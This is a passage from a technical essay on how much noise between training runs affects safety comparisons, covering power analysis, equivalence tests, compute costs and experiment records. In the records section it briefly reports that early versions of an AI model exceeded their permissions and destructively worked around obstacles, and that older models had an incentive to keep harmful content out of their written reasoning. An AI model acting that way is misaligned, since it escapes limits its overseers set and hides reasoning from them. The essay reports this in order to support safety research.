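A conventional test reports an effect when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 SE. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, a figure called its power, the true effect must be another 0.84 SE above that, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting the effect δ equal to 2.80 SE and solving for n gives

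n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ².

With σ = 2 and a one-point effect, the developer needs 63 runs of each recipe, or 126 in total. With a three-point effect, the developer needs about seven of each. Halving the effect or doubling σ quadruples the number of runs needed.

In the speech study, the same formula gives five seeds per system to detect a difference of 0.5 in the error ratio between ethnic groups. For accents, where results varied more between seeds, it gives 94, which Ginjala and colleagues describe as "more than anyone will train". They warn that all these counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the estimate of σ comes from six runs.

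A developer can't safely reuse σ from a similar project either. In the same study, the team also varied how strongly the model compressed audio, and compared the resulting spread with the spread from the seed. The seed produced the larger spread on 23 of 30 measures after training on 460 hours of speech, but on only 6 after training on 960 hours of more varied speech.

### Why finding no difference does not show sameness

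Premise 3 of the predecessor argument is that the changes have a small effect, so supporting it requires the opposite kind of result, evidence that any difference is small. A developer might train two models with each recipe, find no significant difference and report that the filter is harmless. With σ = 2, this test would miss a true fall of one point about 92% of the time and a fall of three points about two-thirds of the time. With fewer runs, it would miss real falls more often, so a filter would be more likely to pass if the developer tested it less.

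Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the recipes differ by at least the equivalence margin δ, which the developer fixes in advance. Statisticians developed the standard method, known as two one-sided tests, to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream much as the original does. The first test's hypothesis is that Δ is −δ or lower, and the second's is that Δ is +δ or higher. The developer may claim equivalence only after rejecting both hypotheses at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for Δ to lie entirely between −δ and +δ.

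Knopov and Shvai derive the number of runs this takes. If the true effect is exactly zero, 80% power requires

n ≥ 2(1.645 + 1.282)² σ²/δ² ≈ 17.1 σ²/δ².

For σ = 2 and a margin of one point, that is 69 runs of each recipe. The 90% interval then extends 0.56 points on either side of the observed difference, so it stays within the margin only if the two averages are within 0.44 points of each other. With fewer than 22 runs of each recipe, the interval would extend past the margin even if the averages were equal.

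The number of runs needed rises steeply if the filter does have a small effect. If it truly lowers refusals by half a point, the recipes are still equivalent within the one-point margin, but showing this with 80% power takes about 198 runs of each. A safety case about refusals may only need to rule out a fall, in which case the developer can drop the upper test. If the true effect is zero, 50 runs of each recipe are then enough.

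| Effect or margin (points) | Runs per recipe to detect an effect this large | Runs per recipe to show equivalence | Runs per recipe to rule out a fall this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 252 | 275 | 198 |
| 1 | 63 | 69 | 50 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

All figures in the table assume σ = 2 and 80% power, and the last two columns assume no true effect. The smallest counts should be a run or two higher, because the developer has to estimate σ from the same runs. Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five runs of each recipe for an equivalence test, even if the formula gives fewer.

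Even a successful equivalence test concerns only Δ. The model the developer releases is a single run with its own ε, and with σ = 2 it would score more than two points below its recipe's average about one time in six. More runs give a better estimate of σ but don't reduce it.

### A failed equivalence test and what it would have taken

Knopov and Shvai developed their method after one of their own comparisons proved inconclusive. They were comparing image classifiers that also had to recognise unfamiliar images. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher "unfamiliarity" score than a familiar one. Two runs of each method gave averages of 0.702 and 0.708, a difference smaller than the 0.01 margin for equivalence. But the 90% interval for the difference was −0.032 to +0.043, which extended beyond the margin in both directions,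 so they couldn't conclude that the methods were equivalent.

In a simulation using the measured spread, this design of two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical. Reaching 80% would take 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference were as large as the observed one.

The figure of 12 is very uncertain because two runs per method give only a rough estimate of σ. Plausible values of σ gave run counts from 4 to several thousand. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method to estimate σ, then a separate experiment with the number of runs the formula gives. They exclude the pilot runs from the final test because reusing the data that determined the sample size may make the test's error rate differ from the stated one.

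They tested this procedure on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. They drew both "methods" from it, so the true difference was zero. When they knew σ from the full collection, the formula worked well, and equivalence tests succeeded in about 79% to 80% of trials. When they estimated σ from a pilot of five runs per method, the tests succeeded in only 66% of trials at one margin and 60% at a stricter one.

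The pilots tended to underestimate σ, partly because small samples often do and partly because this collection includes a minority of very poor runs. Ten pilot runs miss the worst 5% of seeds entirely about 60% of the time. Replacing the estimate of σ with a cautious upper bound raised the success rates to 80% and 78%, but it also raised the average number of runs, including the pilot, from 34 to 50 at the wider margin and from 77 to 121 at the stricter one.

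The same paper shows that σ can vary widely between tests of the same models. For the 25 BERT models, σ was 0.2 points on one task of judging whether a sentence follows from another, and 6.1 points on another such task with far fewer training examples and questions. Showing that two recipes are equivalent within one point would take the minimum of five runs per recipe on the first task and 636 on the second.

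### Comparisons that replication changed

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a team that interpreted its results before measuring σ. The team fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and built five more training datasets to try to raise it. It then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the team had tested.

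Repeating the runs invalidated five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. For example, they had predicted that selecting training examples by a score for the structure of the reasoning would gain more than two points over random selection, but the selected examples gave 69.5 and a random sample of the same size gave 69.0. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. These counts are rough because, with only three runs, the standard deviation σ could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

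The one effect on accuracy that held up was 6.9 points, from adding a second phase of training that included examples with no written reasoning. This is smaller than the range between the three seeds, but averaging over many runs can make an effect clear even when it is smaller than the difference between individual runs. The researchers estimated this one from 15 separately trained models, and randomly relabelling those models would produce so large a difference less than one time in a thousand.

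A finding from a single run can become widely believed, as research on pre-pretraining shows. Pre-pretraining means briefly training a model on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before it sees any natural language. An earlier study reported, based on one run, that this reduced the training text a one-billion-weight model needed by 33%. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested the technique in six natural languages with four artificial languages, two ways of splitting text into tokens and three seeds, in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*.

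For their smallest models, which had about 150 million weights outside the vocabulary, this made 48 combinations. Pre-pretraining helped in all three runs for 20 of them, hurt in all three for 6, and had mixed results for the other 22. If the technique did nothing and each result were a coin toss, about 6 combinations would have gained every time, so 20 is evidence of a real benefit, though weaker than it looks because several combinations share the same baseline runs. English gained consistently in seven of its eight combinations, and one kind of bracket sequence with one tokenizer helped every time in all six languages. The original claim thus had some support, but a researcher with one run in another setting could easily have reported a loss.

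*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports a steadier benefit in larger models. Its main experiments cover three model sizes, up to 3 billion weights, and four mixtures of training text. Average benchmark scores rose in 10 of the 12 combinations, didn't change in one and fell in one. Most of these comparisons are single runs, but their agreement in direction provides partial replication, since 10 or more rises would be unlikely if each result were a coin toss.

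The study repeated one comparison at 3 billion weights with three seeds. The three runs from the previous section scored between 54.0 and 54.5, which implies a σ of about 0.25 points and a 2.77σ threshold of about 0.7. Three runs give only a rough σ, but the reported gain for that mixture was 1.9 points, well above the threshold. The benefit may be steadier here because larger batches make the updates less noisy, and each training step used about 2.1 million tokens, compared with about 65,000 in the experiments of Riazhskykh and colleagues.

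Most of the error bars in the 3-billion-weight study show the spread across successive checkpoints of a single run, not across separate runs. The researchers call a gain stable when it exceeds this spread. But all the checkpoints of a run share the same initial weights and data order, so a gain that comes from a lucky choice of either can still look stable from one checkpoint to the next.

### Testing several changes together

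A new recipe usually contains several changes, and testing each separately would multiply the number of runs. A factorial design needs fewer runs because it uses every run in every comparison. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used one to test five changes to a small language model: dividing layers into experts, switching to the Muon optimizer, replacing most of the attention layers with an alternative that takes less compute, adding extra normalisation, and adding a gate on the output of attention.

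Switching five changes on or off gives 32 combinations. Sengupta trained 16 of them, chosen so that each change was on in half, and repeated each with a second seed. The effect of a change is the average result of the 16 runs with it minus the average result of the 16 without it. Testing one change at a time with the same precision would have taken 16 baseline runs and 16 for each change, or 96 runs instead of 32.

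The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats across repeated runs. After an adjustment for 15 comparisons, an average effect had to exceed about 0.0043 nats to stand out from noise. Experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the attention replacement by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019. The gate's average effect was an increase of 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero.

Replication made one of these effects, the benefit of normalisation, detectable. With only the first seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, assuming that most changes do nothing. Most of them did have an effect, so the estimated standard deviation was about 0.020, nearly six times the later figure and too large to distinguish the benefit of normalisation from noise. Some uncertainty remains because runs with the same seed saw the same data, so their errors may be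 correlated, and two seeds are too few to measure this.

The result for the gate shows that a recipe-level effect depends on the starting recipe. Adding the gate alone to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019 in a single comparison, well above 2.77σ, but the gate had no effect when averaged over recipes that contained other changes. In the largest interactions Sengupta measured, turning one change on appeared to alter the benefit of another by about 0.024 nats, more than the whole benefit of normalisation, though more complicated interactions could account for this. Some pairs of changes appeared to help less than the sum of their separate benefits, and others more. A developer who tests changes separately and adds up the effects could therefore overestimate or underestimate their combined effect on refusals.

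### Selection on noise

A team that tries many changes and keeps the best result tends to keep lucky runs. Suppose it tests 20 changes that do nothing, training one model for each, and compares them with a baseline whose average it knows exactly. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 3.7 points above the baseline. With 100 useless changes, it is about 5 points above. If the team trains the winning recipe again with new seeds, its expected gain over the baseline is zero.

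The problem persists when some changes do work. If the true effects of the changes are centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ, the best estimate of the effect behind an observed gain D is

D × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 0.5 and σ = 2, an observed gain of 4 points corresponds to a true gain of about 0.24. This correction matters most late in the development of a recipe, when the large improvements are already in place and small ones are common.

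A search that compares every new run with the best score so far will also reject most good changes. After 100 useless changes, it has accepted one that scored about 5 points above the recipe's true average. A change that truly adds 2 points must then also be lucky by 3 points to beat that score, which happens about 7% of the time.

AI agents make this more pressing because they can test hundreds of edits in the time a person takes to test a few. An agent that optimises a score cannot distinguish a lucky run from a better recipe unless its instructions require fresh runs. The same two remedies work for agents and people. One is to raise the threshold to allow for the number of attempts. With 20 changes, two single runs would then have to differ by about 8.6 points instead of 5.5. The other, which usually takes less compute, is to use the search only to pick a candidate, then retrain that candidate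 and the baseline with new seeds. Confirming a real four-point gain this way takes about six new runs of each.

Selecting among runs of one recipe is less clearly a mistake. If a developer trains five models and releases the one that refuses most often, that model may really refuse more often than the others. With σ = 2, its score will on average be 2.3 points above the recipe's average. But it would be wrong to credit the recipe with the higher score, because the next model will probably score lower even if nothing changes. This is another reason to suspect that the assured model's 98% was partly luck, especially if the developer rejected earlier candidates for failing the same safety test.

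A good score on one test may also be a poor reason to choose a run. In the speech study, the six seeds differed by only 0.04 points in word error rate on recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. A developer who chose the seed with the best result on the familiar recordings would have picked the one with the worst result on Common Voice.

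### When a few runs are enough

Very large effects don't need this many runs. If an effect is five times σ, the detection formula gives less than one run per recipe. The 0.098-nat benefit of experts in Sengupta's study is about 27 times σ, so it would have been obvious from a single pair of models. In the Greek study, the original Qwen model wrote none of 1,000 reasoning texts mainly in Greek. After fine-tuning, all three seeds wrote almost all of their reasoning texts mainly in Greek. The same three seeds gave accuracy scores too variable to interpret, so the number of runs a developer needs depends on the property being measured as well as on the change.

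The developer still needs some estimate of σ to tell whether an effect is large. With two runs of each recipe and no other information, the gap between the averages must exceed 4.3 times the estimated standard deviation to be significant at the 5% level. A third run of each lowers this to about 2.3 times. Earlier replicate runs of a similar recipe can help estimate σ, though the speech results show how much it may change with the training data.

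A large effect may also have more than one possible cause. Turning on Muon in Sengupta's study also changed the learning rate and divided the weights between two optimizers. The improvement was 14 times σ, which rules out luck, but it can only be attributed to all of these changes together. If the developer's new recipe had lowered refusals by 30 points, a single run would be enough to attribute the drop to something in the recipe, but attributing it to the filter would still require a run in which only the filter had changed.

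## The cost of rerunning training, and cheaper substitutes

The new filter affects pretraining from the first batch, so a run that changes only the filter costs as much as a full training run. That is a few thousand dollars for a model with one billion weights, a few million for one with 32 billion, and far more for the most capable models.

### What one run costs

Developers seldom publish the price of a run, so outsiders usually estimate it from the amount of arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, use this formula:

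cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. The cost estimate assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

OLMo 2 32B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion weights. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) puts its training at about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations over 6 trillion tokens. By the formula, at 25% utilisation on the type of chip that Denain and Wu assume, that is about 1.35 million GPU-hours, or 56 days on 1,000 GPUs. Renting the GPUs would cost $2 million to $4 million. This is a calculated cost, not a disclosed price, and it excludes staff, storage and failed attempts.

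With σ = 2, detecting a one-point effect on refusals takes 126 runs (see the previous section). At this size, those runs would cost between $255 million and $510 million and take about 19 years on the same 1,000 GPUs. Detecting a three-point effect takes 14 runs in total, which would cost $28 million to $57 million.

Small models are much cheaper to rerun. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of one billion weights, varying the initial weights in half of them and the data order in the other half, and report using 23,000 GPU-hours. Each run therefore took about three days on 16 GPUs and would cost $1,700 to $3,500 at the same rental prices. At this size, 126 runs would cost less than half a million dollars. Bitwise reproducibility across different makes of chip would multiply any of these costs several times.

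### How laboratories divide their compute

The final run, which produces the released model, is a small part of what a laboratory spends on research and development (R&D) compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that never come out. Denain and Wu compared three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
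|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion, estimated | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million, disclosed | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million, disclosed | 12.3% | About $27 million |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their totals when they listed in Hong Kong. All three companies' final-run costs are estimates. MiniMax's estimate depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. If Denain and Wu leave out that family of models, the company's share falls to about 12%. OpenAI's total is also an estimate. Epoch AI combined reports of the company's spending with its own calculations for each released model, and excluded the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final one.

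None of these figures covers a closed model released in 2026, and extrapolating from them to one would be unreliable. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which broke a pattern of roughly hundredfold growth with each generation of GPT, though Epoch expected growth to resume. Epoch also calls its figures for OpenAI's R&D spending, which rest on projections by the news outlet The Information, "quite uncertain".

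Repeating every final run once would have added about a tenth to OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. That is expensive, but not out of the question for a company that already spends nine times as much on other R&D. This weakens the usual claim that laboratories can't afford to repeat anything. However, two runs of a recipe give only a crude estimate of σ, and ten runs of each released model would have cost $4.8 billion, nearly the whole R&D compute budget.

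### Single runs in published comparisons

Academic researchers face the same choice with less money, and most seem to settle for one run. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) says single runs are "common practice" because full repeats are often prohibitively expensive. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, say replication across seeds is uncommon at their scale and cite two recent comparisons, of models with 1 to 8 billion weights, that used a single run per method. The two papers agree, but these are researchers' remarks rather than survey results.

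*SPICE* (2026) also used a single seed. It reports validation losses to two decimal places, following an earlier study of similar small models in which the standard deviation across four seeds was as high as 0.011. By the 2.77σ rule, two single runs in the noisiest of those settings would have to differ by about 0.03 before the difference was unlikely to be chance. At that noise level, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in the losses *SPICE* reports could easily be chance.

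Hu and colleagues used three seeds, and one of their results depended on the seed. They tested whether a model learns better if the rows of its weight matrices have to stay at right angles to one another. With the rows grouped in eights, the loss of their smallest model rose by 0.0021 and 0.0022 nats with two of the seeds and fell by 0.0018 with the third. A team that used only the third seed would have reported an improvement. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports a similar case at 3 billion weights, where the effect of pre-pretraining on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points over three seeds. Its main experiments were single runs because those at 3 billion weights alone already used about 1.07 trillion tokens.

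*SPICE* explains its limited replication as a preference for spending compute on tuning each method's settings. That preference has some merit. When Hu and colleagues re-examined a published training method called POET, they found that the released code stored the rival method's weights in bfloat16. Storing them in 32 bits improved the rival by 0.08 to 0.15 nats, about a hundred times the spread between seeds in their own experiments. Repeating the original comparison would have made the measured difference more precise without correcting this error.

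### Small proxy runs

A proxy run tests a change on a smaller model, or for less time, on the assumption that the result will carry over to the full run. Developers make most decisions about pretraining data this way. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this assumption. It trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

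Decision accuracy is the share of all pairs of data collections in which the collection that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. Guessing would score 50%. Models with 150 million weights, which take roughly 2% of the compute of the largest, reached a decision accuracy of about 80% when models were compared by their average score on ten benchmarks.

With 25 collections there are 300 pairs, so the small models picked the wrong collection in about 60. Some of these errors must come from noise in the large models' scores, which varied by as much as 2 points between seeds for some collections. Others may be real crossovers, in which one collection is better for small models and the other for large ones. A ranking at one size can't reveal a crossover. Fitting a curve through several sizes could in principle, but none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried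 gave better decisions than ranking at one size for the same compute.

The average also conceals large differences between tasks. Heineman and colleagues used the same collection of models to measure decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion weights on each benchmark. They scored the models both by the ordinary metric, such as the share of correct answers, and by bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length.

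| Benchmark | Decision accuracy with the ordinary score (%) | Decision accuracy with bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0 | 90.0 |
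| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0 | 76.7 |

On the two mathematics tests, comparing small models by their ordinary scores was no better than chance. Such models solve almost none of the problems, so the differences between their scores are mostly luck. The probabilities they assign to correct answers help because these can change long before a model gets a whole answer right.

Magnusson and colleagues found, however, that small models' probabilities predicted large models' accuracy in programming but not in mathematics. For mathematics, they predicted only the large models' probabilities. The high figures for mathematics in the last column may therefore be a poor guide to how many problems a large model will solve.

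Hu and colleagues provide a second kind of evidence by measuring the same changes at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion weights. Giving each row of a weight matrix a fixed length and a separately learned scale lowered the loss by 0.013, 0.013 and 0.012 nats, so a proxy run at the smallest size would have predicted the benefit at the largest almost perfectly. Then forcing the rows to stay at right angles in groups of 32 raised the loss by 0.0052, 0.0019 and 0.0008 nats, so the smallest proxy would have overstated the harm at the largest size more than sixfold. It isn't obvious in advance which of the two effects would hold steady as models grow. Short runs can also mislead. With the rival's weights stored properly, POET was ahead by 0.009 nats in a short run but behind in a longer one.

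The mathematics results are the most worrying for safety. Suppose a full-size model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests and small models never do it. Proxy runs of the old and new recipes would both show zero failures, whatever the filter did. The developer could instead measure the probability of the dangerous answer, which might rise from one in a billion to one in ten million without producing a failure. That rise would be a useful warning if the small model has some rudimentary form of the behaviour. However, Magnusson and colleagues suggest that such probabilities may partly reflect how much text on the subject a model was trained on. A small model trained without the weapons pages would probably assign a lower probability to weapon instructions, but the developer would learn nothing about whether the large model recognises a request for them as harmful.

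### Branching from a shared checkpoint

If a change affects only a late stage of training, the developer can run several copies, or branches, of that stage from a shared checkpoint. When the stage takes a tenth of the compute, ten branches cost as much as one full run. For the 32-billion-weight model above, a branch over the last tenth of training would cost $200,000 to $400,000, and fine-tuning would usually cost less.

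The Greek reasoning experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* were of this type, since the team started every run from the same released Qwen model. The researchers advise running the seed control before testing any changes. It took few resources, and they learned from it which measurements they could trust. Unlike accuracy, average reasoning length barely changed across the three seeds, staying between 132 and 152 words.

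Branches have a great advantage over proxy runs because they are full-size models and can show behaviours that appear only at full scale. Generating answers also takes far less compute than training, so the developer could give each branch 30,000 requests. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 requests would then appear about three times, or about 30 times if it had become ten times as common. For a change to the reward signal or the fine-tuning data, I expect no other substitute to come as close to a real replication.

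One problem with branching is that every branch shares the same pretraining run, so comparing branches misses the variation between pretraining runs. In the jailbreak study, the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variation in failure rates, and the order of the safety examples accounted for 19%. By those figures, a developer who repeated only the safety training would have seen a standard deviation about √(19/51), or 61%, as large as the one across full runs of the same recipe. The shares are imprecise, but branching certainly underestimates the standard deviation across full runs.

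Branching late in training can miss the effect of a change that would begin early. Researchers do use late branches to judge pretraining data. Heineman and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Blakeney and others that continued training partly trained models on samples of candidate datasets to estimate how good each would be if used from the start. This makes sense for measuring what a dataset adds. But the developer's filter removes pages, and a model branched at 90% of pretraining has already read most of them. The branch measures the effect of removing the pages from only the last tenth of training, which could be nothing even if removing them from the start would lower refusals by three points.

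### Neighbouring checkpoints in place of seeds

Scores go up and down from one checkpoint of a run to the next. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science test, varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. They propose measuring noise as the standard deviation of these late scores divided by their average, which requires no extra training.

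To check whether the variation in benchmark scores between checkpoints can stand in for the variation between runs, researchers compared the two using 20 replicate runs. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. The squared correlation was 0.82 for runs with different initial weights and 0.86 for runs with different data orders, where 1 would mean that one kind of variation predicted the other perfectly.

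This is good evidence that checkpoints can show which benchmarks are noisy. It isn't evidence that the two spreads are the same size. If the spread across seeds were always three times the spread across checkpoints, the correlation would be perfect, and a developer who used one in place of the other would still be wrong by a factor of three. The reason they can differ is easy to see if the score of run r at checkpoint t is written as

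score = μ + ε(r) + u(r, t).

Here ε(r) is the random variation that affects the whole run, as before, and u(r, t) is the variation from one checkpoint to the next. Every checkpoint of a run has the same ε(r), so comparing them measures only u. The size of u also depends on when the checkpoints are saved. Those saved close together, or after the learning rate has fallen almost to zero, will be nearly identical however much separate runs differ.

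Checkpoints from a healthy run also cannot show that another run might go badly. At the largest size that van der Wal and colleagues studied, eight runs were normal and two were bad. A developer who had trained only one of the normal runs would have had no sign of the bad ones.

Averaging over checkpoints is a safer use of the same data. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the late checkpoints of both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on their 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging removes some of u but does not reduce ε, so it gives a more precise estimate of the realised difference between two models but doesn't show how much of that difference comes from the recipes.

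The late checkpoints of a full-size run would be worth testing for a behaviour that appears only at full scale. If the behaviour comes and goes between checkpoints, the final model's result depends partly on when training stopped. Even if every checkpoint passes, the next run of the same recipe might fail.

### Computing the influence of data without retraining

The last substitute tries to calculate what a different dataset would have done. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example i an importance wᵢ, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if the developer leaves it out. They fix the seed, the data order and everything else that could vary. The measured result f, such as the loss on a test question, then depends only on these importances, and for small changes

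f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ.

f(1) is the result of the actual run. The derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ, called the influence of example i, is the rate at which the result changes as that example's importance wᵢ increases. Suppose the loss on some question is 2.0 and the influences of the pages that a filter would remove add up to −0.3. Setting their importances to zero gives a predicted loss of 2.3, so the pages were helping.

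The hard part is computing the influences, because an example changes the weights at one step and every later step builds on that change. An ordinary backward pass covers a single training step, but MAGIC works backwards through the whole run:

1. Starting from the finished model, it computes how the result depends on the final weights and optimizer state.
2. It loads the state and the batch from the last training step. From these it computes how much each example in the batch affected the result through that step, and how the result depends on the state before it.
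3. It repeats this for every earlier step and adds up the contributions of each example.

Storing the state at every step would take too much memory, so the method stores only a few states and recomputes the others when needed. This is one reason the run has to be deterministic.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random parts of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier with 1% of its data removed, the predicted and true losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma test involved fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Predictions got worse as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, because the formula assumes that effects add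 up linearly.

MAGIC estimates how this particular model would have turned out with other data and the same seed, whereas earlier methods aim to estimate the average model that retraining would give. In terms of the three runs A, B and C, MAGIC tries to predict the realised difference between A and C. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that to get the recipe-level effect, the developer would have to repeat the calculation for many seeds and average the results. This requires the replicate runs that the method was supposed to avoid.

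The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a change in the data about doubles its effect. Ordinary training often isn't smooth, as one might expect given how a one-bit change can grow. Developers can sometimes modify the training to make it smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler remedy, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as a fixed starting point. This fits the evidence that networks are most sensitive at the very beginning of training, but the method then can't account for any data from those first steps.

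MAGIC also takes a lot of compute, which may rule it out for the developer's question. One calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each test question needs a separate calculation. The developer could treat the average over all 1,000 requests as a single result, but would have to replace the refusal rate, which is a count, with a measure that changes smoothly, such as the average probability of a refusal. Even then, rerunning the old recipe with the new filter and the same seed would take less compute and give the exact answer. MAGIC is worth the compute when there are many possible filters to compare, because one calculation gives the influence of every example.

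It is also unclear whether it would work for a filter. The experiments removed examples at random, whereas a filter removes nearly everything on one subject. If a few pages on a subject are missing, a model can learn the same things from the remaining pages, but it can't if all of them are gone. The effects of removing pages may therefore be far from additive.

For studying rare behaviour, the method has the advantage that it can in principle be used on the full-size model itself, although no one appears to have tried it on anything near that size. Someone must first find a dangerous answer from the assured model, and the method could then estimate which training pages made that answer more likely and whether a filter would have removed them.

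## Experiment records and what has been traced with them

Calculating the influence of training pages requires the batch and the state of the model at every step, so it works only if the developer kept them or can recompute them. Simpler questions depend on records too. Before blaming the filter for the fall in refusals from 98% to 95%, the developer has to find out what else changed between the two runs. People forget such changes over months of work, and a good record costs very little compared with another training run.

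### What a record has to hold

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to rebuild a model bit for bit: the exact training data, the code that prepares it, the version of every library, all the settings, the initial weights or their seed, the optimizer's state at each checkpoint, and a description of the software and hardware that others can check against a hash. A general description of the data isn't enough, because similar data would give different weights.

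A developer can compare two runs without rebuilding either, but must find every difference between them. Some differences arise after training has started, such as the skipped steps and restarts of Open-1B, the small model whose training anyone can recompute. To restart correctly, its software had to save the number of documents already used from each source, the state of the random number generator, and the tokens left over from a partly filled window. If a restart lost those leftover tokens, every later window would begin at a different place in the text.

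Developers also change recipes deliberately during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an example. Staff who tried early versions of the model saw it exceed its permissions and work around obstacles destructively. The company then added several reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks with a reward attached) to penalise this behaviour. The original plan for the run wouldn't have included them.

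| Item | What to record | What can go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The exact version, including edits not yet saved to the shared codebase | A quick fix that nobody mentioned |
| Data | Every file with its hash, and the order in which training used them | A file that changed but kept its name |
| Settings | Every value, including defaults | A library upgrade that changed a default |
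| Seeds | The seed and type of each random number generator | Different initial weights from the same seed |
| Software and hardware | Library, compiler and driver versions, and the type and number of GPUs | A different order of addition |
| Restarts | The checkpoint, the position in the data, and any repeated or skipped steps | Text that the model read twice or never |
| Manual interventions | Who changed what, at which step and why | A recipe that changed partway through |
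| Reward graders | Their version and instructions, and the exact text they received | A grader that read something it shouldn't have |
| Earlier models | Which models wrote, filtered or scored training data, and the records of those models | A habit passed on from an older model |

For the last row, the developer may have to look back several generations of models. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview learned, early in its training, from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still older ones in the same way, and the oldest had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. An incentive that the company no longer uses may therefore still affect a new model through its training data.

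Hatta also proposes a log of every change that an AI system makes to its own training code and every dataset it generates or selects. Each entry would carry a cryptographic signature, and nobody could delete or alter it. He intends the log for future self-improving systems, but it would already be useful at a company where Claude writes most of the code.

### What trackers log automatically

An experiment tracker is a program that automatically records details of each run. Common trackers such as Weights & Biases and MLflow can log the settings that the training program passes to them, the code version, the installed libraries, and measurements such as the loss at each step. Some also log the type of GPU and how busy it was. These records cover much of the first five rows of the table if the developers have set the tracker up properly.

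Experiment records often don't identify the exact data a run used. A tracker may save a dataset's location but not its contents, so two runs can appear to use the same data even though someone replaced a file between them. Hashing each file would reveal the change, but the developer usually has to turn this on.

Events outside the training program are harder to record. An engineer may replace a faulty machine, or go back to an earlier checkpoint because the loss looked wrong. The tracker may show that the run stopped and restarted, but the reason may exist only in a chat message or the engineer's memory. If the reward comes from a separate grading service, another team can update that service without the change appearing in the training program's log.

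A tracker also logs what the developers told the program to do, which may differ from what it did. Suppose a setting specifies that a grader should read only a model's final answers, but a bug also sends it the model's reasoning. The setting is the same before and after the bug, so comparing the settings of two runs won't reveal the bug. To find it, the developers need to have saved some of the text the grader received.

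### Replaying steps to check a record

A developer can make an honest mistake in a record or falsify it. If training is bitwise reproducible, an auditor can check for both by recomputing parts of the run. For Open-1B, the audit works like this:

1. The auditor loads a checkpoint and confirms that its hash matches the published one.
2. The software works out from the seed which text belongs to the next step.
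3. A single computer repeats the work of all 48 GPUs in the original order.
4. It updates the weights and computes a new hash. If the new hash differs from the published one, the record of that step is wrong or incomplete.

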